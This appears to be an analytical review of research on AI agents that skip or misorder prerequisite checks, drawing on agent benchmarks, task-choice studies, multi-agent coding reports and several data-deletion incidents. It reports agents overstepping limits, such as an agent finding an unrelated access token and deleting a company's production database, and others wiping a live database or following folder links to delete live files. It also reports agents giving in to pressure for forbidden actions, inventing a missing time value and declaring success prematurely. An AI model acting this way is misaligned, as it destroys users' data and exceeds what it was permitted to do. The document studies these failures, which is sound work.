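| Verify the sender's admin password | The login |
| Read the sender's balance | The login and the check on the sender's account |
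| Transfer the money | All five checks |

Of the 720 possible orders of the six actions, 25 are valid. The agent reads the rules in plain language, and nothing stops it from calling the transfer tool straight away. A separate program encodes the same rules and monitors the agent's actions.

A run passes only if every service the agent carried out was allowed, the final database matches the one the program would have produced, and every required check came before the action that needs it. The last requirement rules out lucky guesses. If a customer with $500 asks to send $200 and the agent never reads the balance, the transfer is allowed and the database ends up correct, but the run fails.

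Li and colleagues had GPT-4o write 663 tasks in which different combinations of conditions hold, so the agent should sometimes refuse. They ran the tasks twice. In the first run, the agent had all the rules and tools for its service, which meant 18 to 30 tools. In the second, it had only the tool the customer's request called for and the tools for the matching checks.

| Model (early 2025) | Passed with all tools (%) | Passed with only the relevant tools (%) |
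|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.1 | 78.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.2 | 73.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 43.7 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41.6 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 39.4 | 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32.0 | 67.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 31.1 | 52.8 |

Missing or misplaced checks were the most common type of error, ahead of wrong decisions about whether the action was allowed. Models rarely made mistakes in the tool calls themselves.

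The difference between the two columns helps show whether agents skip checks to save work. The second version removed irrelevant tools but required the same checks, and each check took as many calls as before. If agents had mainly been avoiding those calls, the change should have made little difference, yet most models gained more than 20 points. Much of the trouble therefore seems to be finding the rules that apply. Ease of generation is harder to rule out, because a check becomes a more probable next call when only a few tools are listed.

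In this benchmark, the skipped step was not clearly harder than the transfer, since each check and the transfer take a single call. Skipping all five checks would save five calls, but the published error counts do not separate agents that skipped every check from agents that missed one or made it too late. Pass rates fell for every model except GPT-4o as the number of conditions grew, which is consistent with agents either avoiding work or losing track of long rules.

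Reasoning models did much better. On the 130 health insurance tasks, o1 passed 91.5% and GPT-4o passed 73.9%. The enlarged version has 167 tools, seven services and over 900 tasks. On it, o4-mini-high was among the strongest of 18 models, while many other capable models passed 30% to 50%. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

Agents also gave in to pressure. When a simulated customer kept arguing for a forbidden action, GPT-4o's pass rate on health insurance tasks fell from 82% to 53%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 51% to 26%. An agent may therefore skip a check to please the customer rather than because skipping it is easier.

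### A phone with no signal

A missed prerequisite is easier to notice when the tool fails without it. *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis et al., 2024) tested this with a simulated phone assistant that has 34 tools. In one task, the user asks the agent to send a message while mobile service is off. The first attempt returns a connection error, and the agent has to turn the service on and try again. In a harder version, low battery mode is also on and prevents the service from starting. The agent has to turn off low battery mode, turn on the service and send the message, in that order.

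Lu and colleagues score a run against a graph of milestones, such as "the service is on" and "the message is in the database". The agent gets credit for each milestone it reaches in a valid order. A failed first attempt does not lower the score, which is fair because the user never mentions the setting and the agent may have no other way to discover the problem.

On these tasks, some smaller models beat larger ones from the same company. Claude 3 Sonnet scored 84.5 out of 100 and Claude 3 Opus 74.5, while GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 82.6 and GPT-4 69.2. The larger models tended to issue several calls at once, even when one call depended on another. For instance, an agent might try to switch on the service and send the message in the same turn. Even if the two calls are in the right order, they can fail because the second doesn't wait for the first to finish.

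This is strictly a premature step, but there is no sign that the agents preferred an easy step to a hard one, since changing a setting and sending a message each take one short call. Issuing both calls together saves a turn, so a preference for finishing quickly could have contributed, but we can't confirm this from the scores. The mistake is harmless here because the message fails to send, but with a tool that deletes files, the second call might go through before the first has finished.

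GPT-4o scored 84.0 and did not have the larger models' weakness. All of these models are now old, so the low scores of Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 are weak evidence about current agents.

### Bad order in written plans

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) examines plans before they are carried out. It tests 12 models on a set of 4,209 cases. In 1,109 cases, the model writes a complete plan with all its tool calls. In another 900, it sees the first part of a run, including what the tools returned, and predicts the next one to three actions.

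A language model then judges each answer and assigns any of six error classes. One of them, "logic error", covers invalid dependencies, bad ordering, missing prerequisites and circular reasoning. A plan that differs from the reference plan does not count as an error if it would still work.

| Model | Logic errors, whole plans (%) | Logic errors, next steps (%) | Correct, whole plans (%) | Correct, next steps (%) |
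|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.3 | 16.3 | 74.5 | 77.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.9 | 12.7 | 71.3 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.4 | 16.2 | 64.1 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.2 | 18.0 | 55.0 | 69.2 |
| GPT-4o | 36.4 | 31.3 | 19.5 | 57.6 |

Comparisons down a column are fair because the models were tested on the same cases. GPT-4o's whole plans had logic errors nearly six times as often as GPT-5's. GPT-5's whole plans more often broke an explicit instruction (16.4%) than contained a logic error.

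Comparisons across a row are riskier because the two settings use different cases. GPT-5's rate of logic errors rises from 6.3% to 16.3% when it works one step at a time, but this doesn't establish that it orders steps worse in that setting, where it also gets more cases right. Sun and colleagues compared the settings on 300 matched samples and found a systematic gap in difficulty for the same model, but a gap in overall difficulty doesn't show whether ordering in particular gets better or worse.

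The class is also too broad to measure premature steps, because it includes circular reasoning, which has nothing to do with acting early. The judge may miss a prerequisite that the planner missed too. These figures don't include how much work the missing or misplaced step would have taken, so they can't show whether models left out the harder steps.

A smaller experiment with the same benchmark did vary one kind of ease. Sun and colleagues took tasks that five models had all solved, added alternative tools, gave every tool a cost and told the models to keep the total low. Gemini 3 Pro had both the lowest average cost, 12.5, and the highest share of correct plans, 91.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest cost, 15.4, and tied for the lowest share of correct plans, 82.5%. The opposite pattern would be expected if low-cost tools led models to make bad plans. However, the models were choosing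 between tools for a job, not deciding which job to do first, and with only five models the pattern may just reflect that better planners do better on both measures.

Models can repair many of their plans when someone points out the faults. On 200 ToolSandbox tasks, GPT-4o scored 76.3 when it acted directly, 79.2 when it wrote a plan first, and 83.3 when it revised its plan in response to Gemini 3 Pro's criticism before acting. The critique covered all six error classes, so better ordering may account for only part of the gain.

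### Acting before the checks are complete

The most detailed recent measurements come from Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), who introduced the SafeActBench benchmark in *From Evidence to Action*. Its 656 cases cover work such as customer service, healthcare and running computer infrastructure. In one example, a customer asks for a refund of a duplicate charge. Before issuing the refund, the agent has to find that specific charge, rather than another for the same amount, and confirm that it is a duplicate and qualifies for a refund.

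A program records what the agent has established at each point and compares this with a hidden list of requirements. The agent receives only the task and the tools. This makes the test more realistic than one that puts every rule in the prompt, but some failures may occur because the agent was not told a check was necessary. The requirements seem reasonable. Human annotators agreed about 93% of the time on whether each one was necessary, and when reviewers read 300 of the agents' decisions to act, they disagreed with the program's results on only five.

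Lin and colleagues tested five models, each in two harnesses (the software that runs the agent's loop). The table shows each model's results in the harness associated with its family, such as Claude Code for Claude.

| Model | Acted too early, single action (%) | Succeeded if it acted after all checks (%) | Missing requirement, chain of actions (%) | Missing requirement, branching actions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
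| Claude Opus 5 | 38.8 | 100.0 | 36.4 | 24.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.8 | 97.2 | 29.5 | 27.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.9 | 100.0 | 25.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 37.3 | 97.5 | 23.5 | 31.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 66.9 | 97.7 | 80.3 | 61.4 |

The first column covers runs in which the agent attempted an action. The last two columns come from tasks with several actions, where a later action may need a result from an earlier one, such as a refund number to include in a message to the customer. They count any run in which the agent attempted an action while a requirement was missing, even if the tool blocked that action.

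The second column shows that once agents finished their checks, they almost always called the right tool with the right details, so carrying out the action was rarely the problem.

*Claw-Eval* (2026), another agent benchmark, provides similar evidence. The paper classifies the failures from 100 unsuccessful runs, reviewed by hand, into eight types. The most common, at 21.9%, was missing information gathering, in which the agent acted on an assumption without reading data it had been given.

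In SafeActBench, the skipped work was usually greater than the action it should have preceded. A single-action task needed 6.5 lookups on average, followed by one action. This is what an ease-first agent would get wrong, if ease means ease of completion. But a long list of checks produces many early actions even without any preference for easy steps. Suppose an agent overlooks each lookup 7% of the time, independently. With 6.5 lookups, the chance that it misses at least one is

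$$1 - 0.93^{6.5} \approx 0.38,$$

which is close to Claude Opus 5's rate. A better test would compare tasks that need one quick lookup with tasks that need one slow lookup, and see whether agents skip the slow one more often. SafeActBench does not vary effort in this way.

Agents also cut their checks short in the 175 cases where the right outcome is to investigate and then do nothing. They stopped before finishing the investigation in 22% to 63% of runs on these cases, depending on the model and harness. They took no action in these runs, so an attractive next step is unlikely to be why they stopped early. They may have wanted to finish sooner or thought they already knew enough.

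The harness can change which mistake an agent makes. GLM-5.2 failed by acting too early in 66% of single-action runs with its own harness and 29% with a shared one. But failures from never acting rose from 1% to 37%, so the overall failure rate hardly changed. A benchmark that counted only early actions would have shown a large improvement.

### Knowing the right answer when the evidence is supplied

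Agents do much better when they are given the evidence than when they have to gather it themselves. Lin and colleagues took 100 of the single-action cases, gave models the complete evidence and a proposed action, and asked whether the action was permitted. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered correctly in 95% of cases but completed only 52% of the same cases when it had to investigate and act itself. GLM-5.2, tested in the same harness, answered correctly in 97% of cases but completed only 28%.

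This looks like the pattern expected of ease-first ordering, in which an agent knows the dependency but acts too early. However, the models already had the evidence, so they did not have to say which checks were necessary. All the proposed actions were also valid, although the models correctly rejected 24 extra examples with wrong details.

A second comparison suggests that judgement accounts for little of the gap. It used equal numbers of cases in which the agent should allow an action, block it or wait for more evidence. Whether the evidence was supplied or the agents had to gather it, they were given a proposed action and scored only on whether their final decision was right. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each in its own harness, did only 5.1 percentage points better with the evidence supplied. This smaller gap does not mean that the agents investigated properly, because an agent can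 decide correctly without completing every check.

### When a prerequisite cannot be met

Some tasks have no valid order because a prerequisite is unavailable. The agent should then stop and say what is missing. ToolSandbox includes such tasks, including one that needs the current time when no tool provides it. In that task, GPT-4 made up a time and carried on. GPT-4 scored 33.6 on tasks with missing prerequisites and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 22.3, though both did far better on tasks that could be completed.

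The Agent Planning Benchmark has 400 such cases. Refusing was the right answer in all of them, and the table gives the percentage that each model refused.

| Why the task is impossible | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instructions contradict each other | 80 | 72 | 78 |
| Necessary information is missing | 40 | 19 | 39 |
| A necessary tool is missing | 75 | 16 | 30 |
| A necessary image is missing | 89 | 53 | 64 |

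All three models were much better at spotting a contradiction in the instructions than at noticing missing information. To notice a gap, a model has to work out what the task needs, whereas a contradiction is already in the text. Ease of generation may also contribute, since a plan that ignores the gap looks much like the plans a model has seen for similar tasks. This is a guess, because nobody measured the probability of such a plan against that of a response that points out the gap.

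Lin and colleagues took 43 single-action tasks and, in each, made unavailable a record the agent needed to justify acting. Across 129 runs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash still acted 66 times. In 65 of those 66 runs, the agent had called the tool that should have returned the record.

Most of these agents seem to have made the check and then acted without the answer. This is hard to explain by ease of completion, because an agent that wanted to avoid the work of checking would not have made the call. Ignorance of the dependency is also less likely, since the agents looked in the right place. However, the call may sometimes have come after the action, which weakens this evidence. Lin and colleagues do not claim that the agents had seen the gap before they acted.

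They then varied how the gap appeared:

| What the agent saw | Runs in which it acted, out of 129 |
|---|---|
| It had to look for the record itself | 66 |
| The relevant tool responses, gathered in one package | 45 |
| A claim by the requester that the record had been checked and was fine | 22 |

The last result is surprising because the claim should have encouraged the agents to go ahead. The claim may have drawn their attention to a record they could not find. This drop was clear for all three models, but the drop from packaging the responses was clear only for Qwen3.8-Flash.

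Telling the agents that the task was urgent had no clear effect. If they had been skipping checks to save time, urgency should have made them act more often. However, an experiment with 43 tasks per model could miss a moderate change. Warning the agents directly that missing evidence does not mean an action is safe also had no clear effect.

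## Which task agents pick when they are free to choose

If agents skip checks to save work, they should also tend to pick the smaller job when given a choice. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Revealed Preferences* by offering 20 language models a short and a long version of the same task. The models favored the short version more when the work was tedious than when it was creative. Two engineering reports from early 2026 describe how groups of coding agents chose their work on real projects, and in one, the agents avoided the hard problems.

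### Ten conversions or twenty

In each trial, a model received two lists of the same kind of task, one twice as long as the other. It had to name its choice on the first line of its answer and then do the work. The tedious tasks were converting Fahrenheit to Celsius, sorting words alphabetically and writing numbers as Roman numerals. The creative ones were writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms. Most pairs ranged from 5 items against 10 to 80 against 160. Each model faced 900 choices, with the two lists in random order.

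For each model and task type, Wang and colleagues fitted a curve for the probability of choosing the shorter list:

$$P(\text{shorter}) = \sigma(a + b\log_2 T), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

$T$ is the average number of tokens the model needs for the shorter list, including any reasoning, and $b$ measures how much the choice shifts each time $T$ doubles. For example, with $a=-3$ and $b=0.5$, a model would choose the shorter list half the time at 64 tokens and 88% of the time at 1,024.

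They then averaged each curve over the range of lengths the model had produced. The gap $\Delta$ is the average for tedious tasks minus the average for creative ones. If a model chose the shorter list 80% of the time for tedious work and 50% of the time for creative work, its gap would be 0.30.

The gap tended to be larger in more capable models, with capability measured by the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. The table gives the ordinary correlation and the rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models, so extreme values affect it less.

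| Models | Number | Correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always reason before answering | 9 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Answer without reasoning | 9 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| All except Google's Gemini models | 17 | 0.49 | 0.40 |

The trend is clear only for the models that always reason. Leaving out the Gemini models weakened the overall trend more than leaving out any other family. A correlation of 0.49 means capability accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the gap. With six other measures of capability, the correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.90 for the reasoning models and from 0.32 to 0.78 for the others. It was always positive, but groups of nine or fewer models are too small to show how strong it is.

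### Less work, or less dull work?

A model can have a positive gap without preferring less work. For example, a model that chose the shorter list 50% of the time for tedious tasks and 20% for creative ones would have a gap of 0.30, even though it chose extra work overall. The more capable reasoning models did something similar, choosing shorter tedious lists and longer creative ones. An agent that went by ease of completion would choose the shorter list in both cases.

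The gap may also exist because tedious tasks have right answers. If a model gets each conversion right 99.5% of the time, it has a 67% chance of finishing 80 without a mistake and a 45% chance of finishing 160. A joke acronym can't be wrong in the same way, so a model that selects tasks to avoid mistakes would choose shorter lists mainly for tedious work. But more capable models should make fewer such mistakes, so this explanation doesn't fit well with a gap that grows with capability.

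Anthropic found that its own models preferred harder tasks. For the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, which reports tests of the model, Anthropic assembled 3,600 tasks, showed the model pairs of them and asked it to complete the one it preferred. A separate model rated each task's difficulty from 0 (a one-word answer) to 10 (research). Claude Mythos Preview's preferences rose with difficulty more strongly than those of any earlier Claude model in the comparison. In one case, it preferred designing an artwork about an animal's senses to designing a cheap water filter, even though it considered the filter more useful.

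This is compatible with the tedium result because a task can be difficult or tedious without being both. Converting 160 temperatures, for example, is easy but long. Checking a backup one file at a time is similar, so an agent with these preferences might neglect it even if it doesn't generally prefer easy work. Neither experiment included a task like the backup check.

Older models gave similar answers when asked about their motivation. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) had five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, rate how motivated they were to do each of 1,305 tasks. Repetitive tasks, such as counting to a billion, scored low. Across tasks, motivation ratings correlated at 0.89 with the models' ratings of how challenging the tasks were.

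In a separate session, Nahum and colleagues had the models choose between two tasks in each of 1,500 random pairs. On average, the chosen task had a motivation rating about 12 points higher than the rejected one. The researchers told the models to carry out the task they chose but stopped them before they started. Wang and colleagues let models finish the chosen task, and the two tasks in each pair differed only in length, so their experiment gives better evidence about how the amount of work affects the choice.

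Nahum and colleagues also added a warning to one task in each pair, saying that it was probably too difficult and that effort would make no real difference. The models then chose that task only 12.5% of the time. The warning also said there was "no point in trying hard", so the models may have been following advice rather than avoiding difficulty.

### Choosing one task is not ordering several

In these experiments, a model does one task and never has to do the other. An agent with a list of necessary steps has to do them all, and the total work is usually the same in any order. Putting off a tedious check saves no work unless the agent stops before reaching it. Tedium aversion therefore predicts skipped steps more directly than misordered ones.

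Neither task in a pair depended on the other, so the models could not make a dependency error. In one variation, Anthropic told Claude Mythos Preview that other agents would complete the tasks it left, which made the setup slightly closer to a shared job. The model's preferences stayed broadly the same, but it still did not have to do the rejected tasks later.

In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) had language models play a text version of an alchemy game. On each of 144 turns, a model chose one of six potions and tried to guess its recipe. Each recipe had two or four ingredients, and solving one potion could help with another. People chose two-ingredient potions 61% of the time. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 32B chose them more often than people, while Gemini 2.5 Pro chose them about as often.

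GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B also kept returning to recipes they had already solved. They did well during the game but much worse on a surprise test that covered every potion, because choosing recipes by ease had left them with less practice on the others.

However, easy potions were also more likely to succeed, since a blind guess had a 1 in 12 chance of being right with two ingredients and a 1 in 24 chance with four. The models may have chosen them for the better odds rather than to reduce work. The potions could also be attempted in any order, so starting with an easy one was never invalid.

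### Cursor's agents and the hard problems

Coding projects give agents a much longer list of tasks, and many of them depend on each other. Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, spent months trying to get groups of agents to build a web browser. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026), Wilson Lin describes an early version in which all the agents had equal status. Each agent read a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated the file.

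A lock allowed only one agent to change the file at a time. Agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and 20 agents got through about as much work as two or three. Cursor then removed the lock and made an update fail if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This worked better, but the agents still "avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes instead". They stayed busy for long periods without making progress.

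This description fits ease-first order, but Lin gives no measure of difficulty or count of the tasks agents passed over. Lin also doesn't say whether agents made the small changes before the things those changes depended on. Agents can choose only easy tasks and still do them in an order that respects dependencies, but then the project stalls once the easy tasks run out.

A longer follow-up, Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases*, describes the designs that came before and after this one:

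| Design | Who chose the tasks | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | The agent | It lost track, declared success too early and got stuck on complex details |
| Several agents with a dependency graph | An agent that planned the work in advance | More work got done, but agents could not report problems to each other |
| Equal agents with a shared file | Each agent | Agents waited on locks and kept to small changes |
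| Planner, executor, workers and judge | The planner and executor | The slowest worker held up the rest, and the plan could not adapt |
| Executor that also planned | The executor | It created only a few narrow tasks, did work itself and declared success too early |
| Planners and workers | The planners | The system ran for a week without intervention |

In the final design, a main planner studies the state of the project and writes specific tasks, but does no coding. It can hand part of the project to another planner, which can divide that part again. Each worker takes one task, completes it in its own copy of the code and sends back a report with any concerns. The planner uses these reports to decide what to do next.

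This division of labour may make ease matter less. Workers no longer choose their tasks, and planners don't have to carry out the tasks they write. A planner can write "build the layout engine" about as quickly as "fix this typo", so leaving out the hard task saves it little work. It could still omit the task by mistake or place it too late.

The planners and workers produced most of the browser's code, and the project passed a million lines. Lin also found that requiring every change to be correct slowed the whole system, so Cursor allowed a small, steady rate of errors for other agents to fix. This policy is reasonable for code, where an agent can repair or reverse a change made too early, but it would be a poor one for deleting data.

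### A compiler built from the next obvious problem

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had more success with agents that chose their own work. His *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026) describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler with no agent acting as planner or manager. Each agent claimed a task by adding a small text file to a shared folder, did the work, merged it with the others' changes and removed the file. A fresh agent then started in a new session.

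Carlini writes that Claude usually picked up the "next most obvious" problem. After nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks, costing just under $20,000, the agents had written a compiler of about 100,000 lines. With some help from GCC, an established compiler, it could build a working Linux 6.9 kernel, the core of the operating system, for three families of processors. It also passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

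An obvious problem may still be hard. It may simply be the next failing test, or the step that usually comes next when people write compilers. In the second case, obviousness is closer to ease of generation than to ease of completion. The many descriptions of compilers generally put reading the source code before generating instructions from it, so the familiar order would mostly be valid.

The order in which agents complete tasks is poor evidence of the order in which they choose them, because a hard task tends to be finished late, or never, even if an agent starts it early. The parts of the compiler that remained weak were among the hardest, but this doesn't show that agents put them off. For example, Opus 4.6 could not write a code generator with small enough output for the first stage of booting Linux on ordinary PC processors. The output was more than 60 kilobytes, and Linux allows 32,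 so the finished compiler called GCC for that stage.

The agents also left the assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, until near the end. They could safely do so because GCC's versions were available. This order is consistent with doing the easiest tasks first, but it also makes sense to put off replacing tools that already work.

### One bug that blocked sixteen agents

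At first, the agents could work in parallel because the test suite contained hundreds of separate failures. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to compile a different open-source program, such as SQLite or Redis. But compiling the Linux kernel was one large task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it in their own copies and overwrote each other's changes.

Lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, UT Austin's *Parallel subagents*, use this case to explain when two tasks can run at the same time. If task $A$ reads the files $R_A$ and writes the files $W_A$, and task $B$ reads $R_B$ and writes $W_B$, they are independent only if

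$$W_A \cap (R_B \cup W_B) = \varnothing \quad\text{and}\quad W_B \cap (R_A \cup W_A) = \varnothing.$$

Neither task may change a file that the other reads or writes. According to the slides, even separate files are not always enough, because two tasks can still rely on a shared design that is changing. In the kernel case, every agent was trying to fix the same failure in the same code.

Carlini solved this by using GCC as a reference. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the selected files did not cause the problem. If it failed, the test could compile some of those files with GCC instead and try again. For example, if one of 64 selected files causes the failure, halving the number of possible files each time finds it in six more tests.

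Different agents could now find and fix different bugs. Some pairs of files still failed together even though each file worked on its own, so the agents had to search for those pairs too.

The change helped without altering how agents chose their work. Before it, effectively only one bug was ready to work on, so the agents had no useful choice. GCC could stand in for the parts that did not work yet, so agents no longer had to fix one bug before looking for the next. A group of agents may stall because of the task's structure rather than a preference for easy work.

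### Other reasons to keep to small changes

Cursor's agents may have kept to small changes to avoid conflicts with each other's edits. In describing their preference for smaller changes, Lin's follow-up says that the agents "avoided contention and conflict". If other agents edit the relevant files once an hour on average, at random times, a ten-minute task has a 15% chance of running into a conflict and a three-hour task has a 95% chance. Conflicts were also frequent in Carlini's project, but the agents there resolved them and carried on, so conflicts alone need not stop a project.

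Lin puts more weight on ownership, because no agent in the equal group was responsible for the whole browser. Carlini's agents had no overall owner either, but they had extensive tests that showed what was still broken. Good tests may partly replace a planner by turning a large goal into specific tasks, though a browser is harder to test this way.

Conflict and ownership do not easily explain the behavior of the executor that also planned. It was the only lead agent and was responsible for the whole project, but it too created only a few narrow tasks. Lin thinks it had too many jobs at once, including planning, reviewing code and merging changes.

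The instructions also affected the size of the steps. Carlini told each agent in the prompt to break the problem into small pieces, so agents that took small pieces were following instructions. At Cursor, asking a planner for "many tasks" produced only a few, while asking for 20 to 100 led to much more ambitious plans. When the instructions emphasised implementing web standards, agents went deep into obscure features that few websites use, which was bad prioritising but hardly a choice of the easiest work. Lin concludes that prompts mattered more than the models or the software that ran them.

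Lin found that Claude Opus 4.5 tended to stop early and take shortcuts, while GPT-5.2 was better at staying on a long task. Cursor changed its models and instructions as well as the structure of its teams, so we can't credit its success with planners and workers to the structure alone.

Both reports are developers' accounts of their own systems, and neither has a control group. If a single agent with no other agents to conflict with still left the hard tasks until last, even when other tasks depended on them, ease would explain its choices much better than it explains those of Cursor's fleet.

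## Deletion incidents: what was done before it was checked

Deleting data is harder to undo than the small coding errors that Cursor tolerated. Since mid-2025, several users have reported that an agent destroyed files or a database during routine work, usually with a command whose effects it had not checked. Five of these accounts are fairly detailed. In four of them, a false belief about the environment explains the loss at least as well as a preference for easy steps does. The fifth is not detailed enough to tell.

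### Moving files into a folder that did not exist

In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta asked Gemini CLI, Google's open-source coding agent, to move the files from some coding experiments into a new folder. Slashdot described Gupta, a product lead at a cybersecurity firm, as a "curious product manager" rather than a developer. The agent's command to create the folder failed, but the agent still issued commands to move the files there. The AI Incident Database, a public register of harms linked to AI, records that the agent allegedly carried on as if the folder existed.

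When the destination of a Windows move command doesn't exist, Windows treats it as a new name for the file. In Gupta's analysis, which a report in the AI Incident Database summarises, every file therefore received the same name and replaced the one before it. With three files, A, B and C, the sequence looks like this:

| Command | If the folder `new` exists | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Move A to `new` | The folder holds A | A becomes a file named `new` |
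| Move B to `new` | The folder holds A and B | B replaces A |
| Move C to `new` | The folder holds A, B and C | C replaces B |

Renaming the file would have reversed the first move, and data was lost only from the second move on. If the agent had checked for the folder after moving one file, it could have saved everything. It checked only after Gupta couldn't find the folder and asked it to undo the moves. By then all but one of the files were gone, and the agent could not recover them.

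The agent's plan was in a valid order, since it created the folder before moving anything into it, but the plan didn't include a check that the folder existed.

### A production database deleted to fix a credential problem

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and customers. It kept its database with Railway, a cloud provider. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. The agent was Cursor's, running Claude Opus 4.6. The fullest account is by the company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and it gives this sequence:

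1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing changes.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway.
3. It searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the task.
4. It used the token to send Railway a single delete command.
5. The volume turned out to hold the production database, which PocketOS's customers were using.

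The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's interface did not prompt for confirmation. The backups were in the same volume, so they were deleted too. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy, and Crane spent the next day helping rental companies reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway's chief executive replied to Crane that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". But in the company's later account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the interface executed the request because it carried a valid token, as it would have for any automated script. Railway then recovered all the data and changed its interface so that users can reverse a deletion within 48 hours. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane confirmed the recovery.

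The deletion was therefore reversible, though neither the agent nor Crane could have known that at the time. A slightly different command might not have been reversible. In the Railway forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had wiped tables from inside a database asked for the same recovery. A reply explained that Railway had kept a snapshot that covered the deletion of a whole volume, and called the customer's situation "very different".

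Accounts of the case conflict on several points, including whether PocketOS could have used a token with less access. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular environments, but Abdelwahab lists a type that can be. Crane also says the token was for managing web domains, while Abdelwahab says it gave access to the whole account. Both can be true, because a token can allow more than its intended use requires. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's setup process didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest option led to a token with too much access. Ease therefore played a part in the human choice of token as well as in the agent's actions.

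Retellings introduced other errors. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) states that Anthropic operates Cursor. Anthropic made the model, but Cursor is a separate company. A summary marked as AI-generated in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the deletion to a misread task, but Crane describes an agent that understood its task and added a step nobody had asked for.

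### A live database used as scratch space

In July 2026, a developer gave Claude Opus 5 direct access to a personal website's live database and let it run commands and fix problems on its own. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") (Antipov, 2026) retells the developer's Reddit post.

The agent was using Prisma, a tool that manages the structure of databases. Prisma can compare a database's current structure with the structure its migrations (recorded changes) should have produced. To do this, it empties a scratch database, called the shadow database, and rebuilds it from the migrations. The agent ran the comparison command, `prisma migrate diff`, but gave the live database's address for the shadow database. Prisma emptied the live database and began to rebuild it from an outdated set of migrations.

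A few minutes later the agent wrote that it had to stop and check for damage. It then told the developer that the database was gone. All 22 tables had lost their contents, including users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared altogether because the old migrations did not include them. The developer could recover most of the information from backups and other sources, but still had to rebuild the site and refill the database.

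Antipov describes this as an agent that mistook production for a temporary environment. The sequence also fits an agent that knew the database was live but didn't know that Prisma empties a shadow database. A command named "diff" sounds as though it only compares things, and it would have left the live data alone if the shadow database had been a real scratch copy. A log of the agent's reasoning might show which explanation is right, but Antipov's account doesn't.

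### 614 folders that pointed somewhere else

InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* ("I broke something", 2026) describes a larger loss, reported in September 2026 by a developer working on software for analysing stock options. The developer had told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to copy the necessary files, fix and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. The first 10 of the job's 11 parts went well. In the last, the agent had to rebuild the test copy, which the developer called the mirror.

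Rebuilding the mirror meant deleting the old one first. But 614 of the old mirror's folders were Windows directory junctions, which look like folders but point to another location on the computer, in this case the developer's working files. The agent followed the junctions and deleted the files they pointed to. Of the approximately 55,550 files it deleted, 48,218 (87%) were live and about 7,300 were ones it was meant to delete. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that the deletion took 103 seconds.

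The deletion also damaged the developer's Git repository. Git could still list thousands of file names, but the contents and history needed to restore the files were gone. Other Reddit users suggested recovery software and Windows shadow copies, and said the developer should have kept a copy of the repository on a remote server. InternetUA doesn't report whether the developer recovered anything. The original post has disappeared from Reddit, and *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) notes that nobody has independently verified it.

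If the account is accurate, the agent deleted at the right point in the job, since the old copy had to be removed before a new one could replace it. It also tried to follow the instruction to leave the originals alone. But the deletion was safe only if nothing in the mirror led outside it, and the agent did not check this. Clearing a folder before rebuilding it is a familiar procedure, and this task differed from the usual one only in needing that check.

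### A law professor's lecture notes

In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of constitutional law notes. When he returned from lunch, he found a message from Claude saying it had deleted his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reports that he later recovered the files through Dropbox, which keeps old versions. He published the story as a warning to others.

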